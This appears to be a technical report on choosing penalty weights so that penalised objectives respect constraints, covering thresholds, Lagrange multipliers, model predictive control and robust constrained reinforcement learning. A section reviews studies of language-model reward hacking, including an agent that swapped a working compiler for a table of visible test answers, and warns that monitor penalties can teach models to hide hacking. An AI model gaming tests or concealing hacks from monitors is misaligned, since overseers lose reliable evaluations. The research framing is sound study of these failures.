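In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with most of this but doubts the problem will arise in practice. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system that maximises something minus an ad hoc penalty, "because that looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky suspects they really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He expects them to, even under the approval-based designs Christiano favours.

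Christiano's prediction looks too optimistic given current practice, though he was writing about advanced systems, and today's use of penalties doesn't show that their designers would rely on one for a much more capable agent. Ramirez and colleagues describe fixed penalties as common in deep learning, and some developers add a monitor's judgment of whether the model is hacking to the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that this can teach models to hide their hacking from the monitor, which is in effect a nearest unblocked strategy.

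### Larger networks and sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to test the effect of capability systematically. They define an agent's optimisation power as the effective search space of policies available to it, which is close to the policy set Π. They wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, for four simulated environments (road traffic, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing). They trained agents on each proxy and scored them with a true reward not used in training. Their main experiments varied neural network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

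For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell abruptly, which the paper calls a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a motorway. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many vehicles already on the motorway went faster, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck there.

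The formula for w*(Π) suggests why such changes can be sudden. When the garden route enters the robot's policy set, the threshold jumps from 2 to 10. Designers who tested slightly weaker robots would not have seen an intermediate threshold, such as 4.9, that might have warned them.

The four proxies that resemble a penalty with too low a weight give weaker support. Each contains the right terms but underweights one. Larger networks lowered the true reward for only one of the four, the proxy that underpenalised lane changes, and not for those that underpenalised acceleration, harm to health in a pandemic or jerky movement in the Atari game. Training an agent for longer on the Atari proxy did eventually lower the true reward, so that result depends on how one measures capability.

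Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the agent could control a car's acceleration by changing the size of the steps its choices were rounded to. Finer control adds actions, so this comes closest to enlarging the policy set while holding everything else fixed. As control became finer, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. The agents therefore didn't find violations that yielded much more proxy reward, so a rising threshold may not explain the fall in true reward.

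In another version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised both the proxy reward and the score.

These experiments showed that a flawed reward can work for a small network and fail for a large one. They don't identify an exactness threshold, because the true rewards had no cost budget and the researchers did not look for the lowest weight that would keep each network's behaviour acceptable.

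### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of language models disagree about whether capability increases reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation functions. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was made by training DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3's own rate was only 0.6%. The training may have taught the model new exploits or made it more likely to use exploits it already knew. Only new exploits would enlarge its policy set, and the comparison can't show which happened.

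Training length has no consistent effect either. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that hacking emerged in the middle of training, between episodes 200 and 800, as agents became able to find exploits. It emerged gradually in 67% of cases and suddenly in 24%. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), extending training on easy programming problems from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate almost unchanged. Honest code earns nearly as much as a hack on easy problems, so the model gains little from hacking even after discovering it.

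Other results suggest that more capable models hack less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two reward designs. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models and showed no significant trend over time. o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these. The results also don't rule out that hacking has merely moved to harder tasks.

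In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones had smaller gaps, though no model's gap was zero.

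This result is weaker evidence about incentives than it seems, because most of the gap came from programs whose features worked alone but not together, and deliberate exploits were rare. A weak model that never tries to cheat may still have a large gap because it can't build a working system. In this report's terms, the stronger models had better compliant options, which tends to lower the threshold.

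One of the rare exploits shows the opposite effect. In a run to build a C compiler, the agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it used only the visible score. Only a penalty of more than 44 percentage points of visible score would have reversed that choice, whereas no penalty was necessary before the agent discovered the table. If the genuine compiler had passed 90% of the visible tests, a penalty of just over 7 points would have been enough.

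The model's parameters stayed fixed, so the optimisation came from the search around it. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often grew worse. A longer search gives an agent more chances both to improve a genuine program and to find an exploit.

Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three puzzles harder in five stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and most of the puzzles. Thaman likewise found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured less hacking on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, probably because the hacks were also harder to carry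 out.

The reward formula from *SimHack* can produce both patterns. If a hack succeeds with probability q and honest code with probability p, the threshold is 3(q − p), or zero if honest code does better. For a weak model with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the threshold is 0.3. A stronger model might have p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, which gives 1.8, and a very strong one p = 0.95 and q = 1, which gives 0.15. In this example the threshold rises with capability and then falls. Harder tasks lower p again, so a model that looks safe on familiar problems could return to the middle range, where the threshold is high, when users give it harder ones.

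The same formula shows why removing loopholes can work without changing the penalty. Closing a loophole lowers q, and deleting violating policies from Π can't raise the threshold. Thaman reports that simple changes of this kind cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing task success.

None of these hacking rates tells us the penalty weight at which a model stops hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling the rates across studies because the models differ in training, prompting and tasks as well as in size. To measure the threshold directly, researchers could train models of several sizes in the same environment, each with a range of penalty weights, and find the lowest weight that works for each model.

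## Why a shrinking margin can go unnoticed, and how to measure it

An operator can count the delivery robot's violations but can't observe its margin directly. The weight w is in a configuration file, but the threshold w* depends on the returns from routes that a compliant robot never takes, so its logs don't include those returns. The margin can therefore shrink almost to nothing without any change in the robot's behavior.

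### The argument step by step

The case for expecting no warning runs as follows.

1. While w exceeds w*, every policy that maximises the penalised objective also solves the constrained problem.
2. The constrained problem doesn't contain w, so an optimal agent behaves the same way whether w exceeds w* by a lot or a little.
3. A record with no violations therefore shows that w* has not risen above w, but not how close it has come.

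Suppose two robots work in different cities, each with a penalty weight of 5 and a budget of 0. In both cities the safe route returns 10 and tramples no flowers, while the shortcut tramples one unit of flowers. The shortcut returns 12 in the first city and 14.99 in the second, so after the penalty the safe route leads by margins of 3 and 0.01. Both robots take the safe route on every trip, and both logs show a return of 10 and no trampled flowers. If the shortcut's return then rises by 0.02 in both cities, the first robot keeps taking the safe route and the second switches to the shortcut on every trip.

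Collecting more data doesn't help. After 10,000 trips without a violation, an operator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03%, but this bound is the same in both cities and holds only while conditions don't change.

Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, prove a version of step 2 for controllers that re-plan at every step with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The best plan is a piecewise linear function of the current state and the penalty weight, and some of the pieces extend to arbitrarily large weights. On those pieces the plan can't depend on the weight, because it would then grow without limit, and the hard limits on the controls keep it bounded. They use this result to compute the limiting plan without tuning the weight, but it also means that an operator can't tell from the plan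 how much margin is left.

The robot's average return is also an unreliable guide. It falls if roadworks slow the safe route, which raises the threshold, but it falls just as much if both routes lose the same amount, which leaves the threshold unchanged. In the city with the richer shortcut, the return stayed the same even though the threshold rose.

### When violations give a warning

The argument assumes an optimal agent, but trained agents are only approximately optimal. By the earlier bound, a robot whose penalised score is 0.006 below the optimum can take the shortcut on at most 0.2% of trips when the margin is 3, but on up to 60% when it is 0.01. These are upper limits, since the robot might lose all 0.006 by driving a little slowly, and then it would commit no violations even with a small margin.

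An agent trained with an entropy bonus gives a more dependable signal. By the earlier formula, a robot trained with a bonus of strength τ takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + exp(margin/τ)). The table gives this probability at a penalty weight of 5 for different amounts of extra return from the shortcut.

| Gain | Margin | Shortcut's share of trips, τ = 0.5 | Shortcut's share of trips, τ = 0.1 |
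|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 12% | 0.005% |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 45% | 27% |

With τ = 0.5, violations become almost fifty times as frequent as the margin falls from 3 to 1. An operator who knows τ can even calculate the margin from the share p of trips that use the shortcut, because the formula rearranges to

margin = τ · ln((1 − p)/p).

With τ = 0.1, however, the robot takes the shortcut only once in about 22,000 trips at a margin of 1. Violations reach 1% of trips when the margin has fallen to 4.6τ, which is 2.3 for the stronger bonus (τ = 0.5) and 0.46 for the weaker one (τ = 0.1). An operator who deploys only the policy's most likely action doesn't see this early rise in violations.

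Some methods also change τ during training. Soft actor-critic, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, adjusts it to keep the policy's randomness near a target. If the robot's only decision were which route to take, constant randomness would mean a constant share of shortcuts, whatever the margin. τ would change instead, falling from 0.5 to 0.17 as the margin fell from 3 to 1. A real robot makes many decisions, and randomness can move from one to another, so neither the share of shortcuts nor τ would be a reliable measure of the margin.

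Violations can also begin in some places before others. Suppose the robot passes twenty corners it could cut. Cutting any of them counts as one unit of violation, and the gains are spread evenly from 2 to 4. If rising demand increases all the gains in proportion, the largest reaches the weight of 5 after a 25% increase, and the smallest only after 150%. An operator who sees trampling at the first corner then has time to prevent it at most of the others, although the robot has already crossed the task's threshold, which is the largest ratio of gain to violation. If the gains all lie between 3.9 and 4, the robot starts cutting every corner between increases of 25% and 28%, so the operator has little time to act after the first violation.

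Such signals are often too rare to use. At a rate of 0.2%, a robot that makes 20 trips a day takes the shortcut about once every 25 days, and an operator would need many months to notice that the rate had doubled. If a single violation is a collision, waiting for violations means allowing the harm the penalty was meant to prevent. The signal can also come too late if the threshold jumps, as it does when the robot learns to reach the botanical garden. And a frozen policy's violation rate doesn't respond to the new gain until someone retrains the policy.

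### The margin as a multiplier

Although the margin is absent from the agent's behaviour, it appears in the solution of the optimisation problem. To see it, write the excess over the budget as a separate variable s, called a slack variable. The penalised problem becomes

maximise R(π) − w·s, subject to C(π) ≤ b + s and s ≥ 0.

Slack lowers the score, so the best slack for any policy is the smallest the constraints allow, max(0, C(π) − b). Substituting this value into the score gives the original penalty. Falsone and colleagues prove this equivalence for their quadratic problems.

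Now attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the first constraint and a multiplier ν ≥ 0 to the second. The Lagrangian is

L = R(π) − w·s + λ(b + s − C(π)) + ν·s,

and collecting the terms in s gives

L = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) + (λ + ν − w)·s.

The multiplier ν now takes the place of the rule that s can't be negative, so s may have any value. If λ + ν − w were not zero, some choice of s would make L arbitrarily large. The dual problem looks for the multipliers that make the maximum of L as small as possible, so it rules such values out. Therefore

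ν = w − λ.

The multiplier ν is how much the penalised score falls per unit of forced violation. If the robot in the first city has to overspend by 0.1, it gains 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so its score falls by 0.3, or 3 per unit. In the second city, the same overspend gains 0.499 and incurs the same penalty, so the score falls by 0.001, or 0.01 per unit. The two robots take the same route on every trip, even though ν is 3 in the first city and 0.01 in the second.

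Because ν can't be negative, λ can't exceed w. Once the agent violates the constraint, s is positive, ν is zero and λ equals w. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for requirements that must hold at every data point. A training method that caps every multiplier at γ solves the dual of a problem that permits violations but penalizes them by γ per unit.

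With a budget of zero, every λ from 2 to 5 solves the first robot's dual problem, so a solver could return any ν from 0 to 3. When V is concave, w* is the smallest multiplier, so the returned ν may be smaller than the margin but can't be larger.

### Reading the multiplier from a solver

The measurement that takes the least work suits planners and small models that already use an optimisation solver. The engineer writes the penalty with a slack variable s, solves the problem for current conditions and records ν, which a linear-programming solver lists as the reduced cost of s. Repeating this whenever the robot re-plans gives a running record of the margin. If the multipliers may not be unique, the engineer can also solve the constrained problem at the original budget and at a slightly looser one. For the first robot, raising the budget from 0 to 0.01 raises the best return from 10 to 10.02,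 so λ is 0.02/0.01 = 2.

This method can miss violations far from the current plan. In the cosine problem, at a weight of 1, a solver that takes small steps would return a λ of 0.75, which gives a ν of 0.25, although the true margin is −1. For a controller that re-plans, ν describes one plan from one state and may be smaller a minute later. If ν is zero, the engineer can't tell how far the weight is below the threshold.

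A trained neural network doesn't come with a solver, but many safe-learning algorithms adjust a multiplier during training, and an engineer can read that instead, though it is much noisier. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that an oscillating multiplier visibly disturbed learning, and that raising the multiplier's learning rate could sharply degrade performance. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a suite of simulated robot tasks, reports that a high rate causes oscillation and a low one slows convergence. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the average multiplier on the training tasks peaked at 25% to 46% of its permitted maximum and then declined slowly, so the reading depends on when the engineer takes it. An average from late in training, after the cost has settled at the budget, is safer than the final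 value.

### Solving the constrained problem for the new environment

An engineer with a model of the new environment can drop the penalty and impose the budget as a hard limit. Solving this problem gives V(b). The engineer then solves it again for larger budgets u, up to the highest cost any policy could incur, and calculates (V(u) − V(b))/(u − b) for each. The largest of these ratios estimates w*, and subtracting it from w gives the margin.

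This takes more computation than reading a multiplier, but it reveals distant violations. In the cosine problem, raising the budget from 0.6 to 0.7 gives a ratio of 0.86, and raising it to 1 gives the true threshold of 2. The method also measures the size of a shortfall. In a city where the shortcut returns 18, the ratio is 8 and the margin is −3, whereas the solver for the penalised problem would return only ν = 0.

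The estimate can come out too low if the engineer tests too few budgets. A violation of 0.1 that gains 0.8 has a ratio of 8, but if the smallest budget tested is 0.5, the same gain gives a ratio of only 1.6. Errors in the model also carry over in full, so the estimated margin is 1 too high if the modeled return of the shortcut is 1 too low.

Harder constraints add further error when a neural network replaces an exact solution. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) bounds the error in solutions found through multipliers. The bound is tighter when the network can represent more functions and looser when the requirements are stricter, which also means larger multipliers. For a given weight, a larger multiplier means a smaller margin, so the bound is loosest when the margin is smallest and an operator most needs a guarantee.

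### Lowering the weight in simulation

A third method needs only a simulator and the original training procedure. The engineer retrains the robot in the new conditions at the current weight, then at lower weights until violations begin. If the robot complies at a weight of 2.5 but violates the constraint at 1.8, the threshold is probably between them, and further runs can narrow the range. If violations already occur at the current weight, the engineer tries higher weights instead.

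In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran such a sweep on eight standard tasks. They trained agents at 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They plotted return against cost and used the slope as the extra return per unit of allowed cost. The slope varied between tasks and between cost limits within one task. They penalized every unit of cost, not just the excess over a budget, but when V is concave, the lowest weight that brings the cost down to b is still w*.

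Their results also show that one run per weight isn't enough. On the PointGoal navigation task, the weight they selected for a cost limit of 10 gave an average cost of 8.5, with a standard deviation of 4.8 between seeds, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. The whole study, which also compared methods of adjusting the multiplier, took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. At the same average per run, a sweep of 25 weights with ten seeds each would take about 5,700 core-hours for each new environment. A coarser sweep takes less compute but is less precise. The weights tested in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* rise about threefold at each step, so they would locate a threshold only to within a factor of three.

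A sweep misses any violation that training doesn't discover. This is especially likely if the engineer saves time by starting every run from the policy that complied at the previous weight, because that policy may never try the shortcut.

### Training an agent without a penalty

The quickest simulation test is to train one agent on reward alone and another to stay within the budget, then divide the difference in their returns by the amount by which the first agent exceeds the budget. If the result is above w, the weight is too low, provided that the second agent is close to the best compliant policy.

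A measured ratio below w doesn't show that the weight is high enough, because an agent trained on reward alone finds the violation with the largest total gain, which may not have the most gain per unit of cost. Suppose one shortcut gains 6 at a cost of 1, and the robot can add a second on the same trip that gains 2 more at a further cost of 3. Without a penalty, the robot takes both, gaining 8 at a cost of 4. The ratio is 2, so the margin at a weight of 5 appears to be 3. But the first shortcut alone has a ratio of 6, so the true margin is −1.

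Averages published by Spoor and colleagues allow a similar calculation between two penalised agents. On PointGoal, the return rose from 5.8 to 23.8 as the cost rose from 8.5 to 25.5, a gain of 1.06 in return per unit of cost. On PointPush, where the robot pushes a box, the return rose from 0.9 to 5.0 as the cost rose from 11.9 to 28.1, a gain of 0.25 per unit. If these agents are close to optimal, a weight of 0.5 is too low to hold PointGoal to the lower cost. The PointPush figures don't show whether that weight is high enough for PointPush.

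This test underestimates the threshold if the unpenalised agent is too poorly trained to find profitable violations, and overestimates it if the compliant agent is poorly trained. Even with perfect training, none of the four tests can detect damage that the cost function doesn't count, such as damage to the newly seeded lawn.

### Multipliers as signs of difficulty

Luiz Chamon, Alejandro Ribeiro and their co-authors have used multipliers to find which requirements are hard to meet. *Resilient Control* (2020) relates the multipliers to how much performance would change if a designer relaxed each requirement. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, define a constraint's difficulty as this sensitivity. Their method relaxes each constraint until the gain from relaxing it a little more equals the penalty the user has set for doing so. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023)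 extend the idea to sequential decisions in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

A fixed penalty adds the same amount, w, to the objective for each unit by which a constraint is relaxed. The constraint therefore stays in force if its multiplier, λ, is below w and loosens if λ is above w. Hounie and colleagues use λ to measure how difficult a constraint is to satisfy, and they illustrate how it grows without limit as a requirement approaches the point where no model can satisfy it. An operator could therefore treat a steep rise in λ as a warning that compliance is becoming impossible, which no increase in w would fix.

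*Primal Dual Continual Learning* (Elenter, Javidi and colleagues, 2023) uses this signal to decide how many old examples to store from each task. A model learns a series of tasks under constraints on how much it may forget of the earlier ones, and it can store only a few old examples. The method stores more examples from tasks with larger multipliers, because remembering those tasks interferes most with learning the new one. The paper proves that a multiplier indicates sensitivity up to an error that grows when the model is less expressive or any task has few examples.

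Rare situations are a particular problem. When a requirement must hold at every data point, Boero, Hounie and colleagues show that the multiplier at a point is the sensitivity there divided by the probability of encountering that point. Suppose that allowing one unit of violation at a certain junction would raise the robot's average return by 0.2, and that one trip in a hundred passes the junction. The multiplier is 0.2/0.01 = 20. A weight of 5 is far too low because it subtracts only 0.05 on average for that violation, less than the 0.2 the robot gains. But a sample of 100 trips has a 37% chance of missing the junction, in which case an estimate from the sample would miss the largest multiplier.

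Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, tested whether a neural network can predict multipliers for examples it has not seen. They compared its predictions with multipliers they had computed separately. One measure was the AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher value to a random binding constraint than to a random non-binding one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The other measure was the rank correlation between predicted and computed multipliers, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly.

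| Task | Constraints that bind | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 0.47% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Controlling power flow in a grid | 5.13% | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Predicting whether workflows of language models solve coding tasks | 54.08% | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Making a language model forget selected facts | 80.00% | 0.71 | −0.05 |

On the first three tasks, the network identified which constraints bind well but ranked the full set of multipliers poorly. The paper attributes the low correlations partly to the many multipliers near zero, whose order means little, and reports that the network ranked the most important constraints well on the same tasks. On the digits, imposing constraints from groups of unseen images and solving the problem again worsened the objective more for groups with higher predicted multipliers, as it should. One image with a high multiplier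 was a seven that looked like a one.

These results support using learned multipliers to decide where to look, but not yet subtracting a learned multiplier from w to calculate the margin. The margin depends on the multiplier's size, and the published scores measure only detection and ranking.

### A separate multiplier for every state

A single multiplier covers the whole task, so it can't show an operator where the agent is close to danger. Some methods train a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state, but the training is unstable. *GUARD* (2023), another robot benchmark, found that an early network of this kind led to higher costs than a single multiplier, especially on the simulated robots Swimmer and Ant. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that when the network raises the multiplier too far in one state, the error spreads to nearby safe states. When the policy changes,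 the network can also lose the penalties it learned for states that are still dangerous.

Their method adds a quadratic penalty, which responds to violations immediately, while the multipliers adjust more slowly. It also replaces the usual gradient step on the multipliers with supervised learning. At each update, the network learns to output, for each state, the old multiplier plus the penalty factor times the expected future cost, or zero if that sum is negative. The researchers compared the method with seven others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each. It had the best overall balance of return and cost, and it oscillated less than the older multiplier network. When they restored the gradient step, training became less stable again.

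Maps of the multiplier at different positions and speeds provide evidence of how well the networks identify risk. In a task with obstacles, the new network separated the obstacles from safe ground. As speed increased, its multipliers rose around the obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner. The older network rated almost everything as high risk at high speed. In a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, the new network's map was symmetrical for a stationary robot and shifted towards the right-hand side for one moving east. The agents had rarely reached the highest speeds in training, so the new network generalised to some extent.

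Zhang, Yang and colleagues call these multipliers well calibrated without comparing them numerically with measured outcomes. The maps don't establish calibration without that comparison. The paper tests unusual speeds but not new tasks or dynamics.

A high multiplier may also mean only that a state is dangerous, not that the robot gains much by violating the constraint there. If a robot is already inside an obstacle, no policy can undo that violation, so the multiplier's target rises at every update, however little the robot gains by being there. The network also takes the state as input, not the reward function. If the shortcut's return rises from 12 to 14.99 after training and nothing in the robot's observations reveals it, the network's output stays the same while the margin falls from 3 to 0.01.

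## Choosing one weight for a whole range of conditions

An agent can need different penalty weights at different moments even if nothing in its environment changes. This is easiest to see in model predictive control, where at every step the controller measures the current state, finds the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, and carries out only the first action. Each state creates a new constrained problem with its own multiplier and exactness threshold, but the engineer normally chooses one weight in advance for all of them.

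### Every feasible starting state

In *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) gave the condition that this weight must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier over every feasible starting state, meaning every state from which some plan obeys all the constraints. A plan usually has several constraints, each with its own multiplier. Wu and Braatz (2024) give the general rule that the weight must exceed the "dual norm" of these multipliers. If the penalty adds up the violations, the dual norm is the largest single multiplier.

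A small vehicle that Falsone and colleagues use as a test case shows how much the threshold can vary between states. At each step, the vehicle's position changes by its current speed, and the controller can change the speed by at most 1. The speed should stay between −1 and 1, but the controller may break this limit and incur a penalty. The controller minimises a loss that sums, over the planned steps, the squared distance from a target and 0.1 times the squared change in speed.

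Their controller plans three steps ahead, but a two-step version is easier to work out by hand. Suppose the vehicle is d units from the target, with d above 1.55, and is moving towards it at a speed of 0.5. The limit lets it speed up by 0.5. Exceeding the limit slightly would reduce the loss by 2d − 3.1 per unit of excess speed, so the threshold for the weight is 6.9 at a distance of 5, 16.9 at a distance of 10 and 196.9 at a distance of 100. A weight of 10 therefore keeps the vehicle within the limit at a distance of 5, but not at 10 or 100.

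The vehicle can obey the limit from any position if its speed is at most 2, so the feasible states include arbitrarily large distances. No finite weight prevents violations from all of them. If the engineer can rule out distances above 10, a weight of 18 is enough for the two-step version.

Nobody can find the largest multiplier by hand for a realistic controller. According to Falsone and colleagues, Kerrigan and Maciejowski proposed a procedure but judged it computationally intensive, because it must list every combination of constraints that could bind at once. The vehicle's three-step plan has 12 constraints, an upper and a lower limit on each speed and each change of speed. Because the plan consists of three numbers, normally no more than three constraints can bind at once, which leaves up to 299 combinations. A ten-step plan has 40 constraints and up to 1.2 billion combinations.

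Engineers therefore tend to guess the weight. Jerez and colleagues state the same condition and add that the bound is generally unknown in advance, so they treat the weight as a setting to tune. Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015) face the same difficulty in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, where they control a fermentation process with 12 state variables. Random disturbances with no limit on their size can push the process into almost any state, so the engineers can't rule out the states with large multipliers.

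### What the plan converges to as the weight grows

Falsone and colleagues avoid the search for the largest multiplier by solving the problem once, for every state and weight. The solution has a separate linear formula in each region of states and weights. They keep only the regions that extend to arbitrarily large weights, where the plan no longer depends on the weight. These regions give the plan that each state's solution approaches as the weight grows.

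They prove that wherever the constraints can be met, this limiting plan solves the original constrained problem. Where the constraints can't be met, it has the lowest loss among the plans that make the total violation as small as possible.

In one test the vehicle started at a speed of 4.5, far too fast to get within the limit in one step. The controller braked for three steps, until the speed was low enough for a compliant plan to exist, then followed the constrained optimum. Its path matched that of a controller that explicitly minimised violation first and loss second.

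The proof also shows that, for any bounded set of states, one finite weight produces the limiting plan everywhere in the set. This is why ruling out large distances was enough for the vehicle. The set may include states from which compliance is impossible, and there the same weight gives the smallest possible violation.

These results hold for quadratic objectives, linear constraints and an exact model. The computation also grows quickly. Softening constraints multiplies the worst-case bound on the number of regions by a factor that depends on how many constraints the engineer softens. For the six speed limits in the three-step example, the factor is 924.

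### From starting states to environments

The same idea applies to learning agents if a set of environments takes the place of the set of starting states. Let E be the set of cities in which the delivery robot may work, and let w*(e) be the exactness threshold in city e. Define

W(E) = the supremum, over all e in E, of w*(e).

Any weight w above W(E) is a uniform weight, meaning that it is exact in every city in the set, because the proof of exactness applies to each city separately. The margin in each city is at least w − W(E), so a robot there whose penalised score is σ below the best exceeds its budget by at most σ/(w − W(E)).

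In theory, using the same weight in every city doesn't reduce the return in any of them, even where the weight is far higher than necessary, because the optimum doesn't depend on how far the weight exceeds the minimum needed.

Designers can bound W(E) without knowing each threshold. If no violation in any city gains more than G over the best compliant policy, and every violation exceeds the budget by at least c, then W(E) is at most G/c. Such bounds can be loose because they combine the worst cases from different cities. Suppose the safe route returns 4 and the shortcut 12 in one city, while in another they return 10 and 18. The shortcut exceeds the budget by 1 unit in both, so both thresholds are 8. A designer who knows only that safe routes return at least 4 and shortcuts at most 18 would get a bound of 14.

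The formula for delayed failure extends in the same way, using the longest time to failure in any environment. Adding icy roads to a car's range of conditions therefore raises the guaranteed penalty on dry roads too, from 35 to about 1,940 in the earlier example.

If no such bound is available, the designer can measure the threshold in a sample of simulated cities and set the weight above the largest threshold measured. If the robot's next city is drawn at random from the same population as the sample, the chance that its threshold exceeds the largest of n measured thresholds is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1% for a sample of 99. This estimate doesn't cover cities of a new kind or limit how far a threshold might exceed the weight. It can also be wrong if the measurements are wrong, for example because training failed to discover a violation.

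### Ranges that no finite weight covers

W(E) can be infinite even if every city has a finite threshold. Suppose the shortcut always gains 2, but fences protect the flower beds better in some cities than in others, so the damage c from taking the shortcut can be any positive number up to 1. The threshold in each city is 2/c, which grows without limit as the fences improve. W(E) can also be infinite if the set puts no limit on the rewards or on the time to failure.

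A designer can still use a finite weight by tolerating very small violations. Suppose some policy complies in every city and no violation gains more than G. An optimal policy must score at least as well as the best compliant one, so its penalty, w times its excess over the budget, can't be more than G, and its excess is at most G/w. In the fenced cities, a weight of 20 limits the excess to 0.1 units, although the penalty isn't exact in all of them.

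If no policy can comply in some city, the designer has to either leave that city out of E or accept the smallest possible violation there, as in Falsone and colleagues' limiting plan.

The multiplier bound that Wang and colleagues use is infinite, and so useless, if the cautious policy's unused budget has no positive minimum across the set of conditions. The thresholds themselves may still all be low.

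### One policy for every environment

A uniform weight protects only agents that re-optimise, because a frozen policy doesn't use the weight. For a policy that must work unchanged in many environments, Wang and colleagues propose robust constrained reinforcement learning. Designers specify an uncertainty set, a collection of environments with different transition probabilities, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return among those whose worst-case cost stays within a set limit. The paper's motivating example is a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because its training model was inaccurate.

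A policy that meets the robust constraint complies in every environment in the set, even if it learns nothing further, but it usually earns a lower return. Suppose the familiar route returns 10 and is free of flowers in the old city but not in the new one, while a detour returns 9 and is free of flowers in both. A robust policy takes the detour in both cities and earns 9, whereas a robot that re-optimises under an adequate weight takes the detour only in the new city and earns 10 in the old one.

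The protection also depends on the choice of uncertainty set. Wang and colleagues study one called δ-contamination, in which the next state comes from the training model with probability 1 − δ and from an arbitrary distribution otherwise. If δ is 0.01, the delivery robot in the worst case has at least a 1% chance of landing in a flower bed at every step. No policy can then meet a budget of zero, so a set chosen out of caution can make the problem unsolvable.

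The usual Lagrangian method, which looks for a multiplier λ and maximises R(π) − λC(π), can fail here. In a single environment, this objective is the total of one combined reward, and randomising makes the best return V a concave function of the budget. In the robust problem, the environment with the lowest return may not be the one with the highest cost, so the objective can combine the return from one environment with the cost from another. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the worst-case occupation measures don't form a convex set, so the standard proof of a zero duality gap fails. This doesn't show that there is a gap, but a version of the robot example has one.

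Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability p each time it reaches a certain junction, and its budget is 0.5. In city A it passes the junction once, so its return is 10 + 2p and its cost is p. In city B the safe route leads back to the junction half the time, so the robot's cost is 2p/(1 + p), the probability that it eventually takes the shortcut. Every delivery in city B returns 15, so the worst-case return comes from city A and the worst-case cost from city B. The best compliant choice is p = 1/3, with a worst-case return of 10.67.

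No multiplier leads to this choice. The Lagrangian objective is 10 + 2p − λ · 2p/(1 + p), which is highest at p = 1 if λ is below 2 and at p = 0 if λ is above 2. When λ is exactly 2, p = 0 and p = 1 tie, and every value between them scores lower. A method that raises λ when the robot is over its limit and lowers λ when the robot is under it would therefore swing between always taking the shortcut and never taking it.

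A penalty on the excess alone still works, because its threshold doesn't depend on concavity. Always taking the shortcut raises the worst-case return from 10.67 to 12 and exceeds the budget by 0.5, so the weight must be above 2.67. At a weight of 3, always taking the shortcut scores 10.5, which is less than the compliant choice's 10.67.

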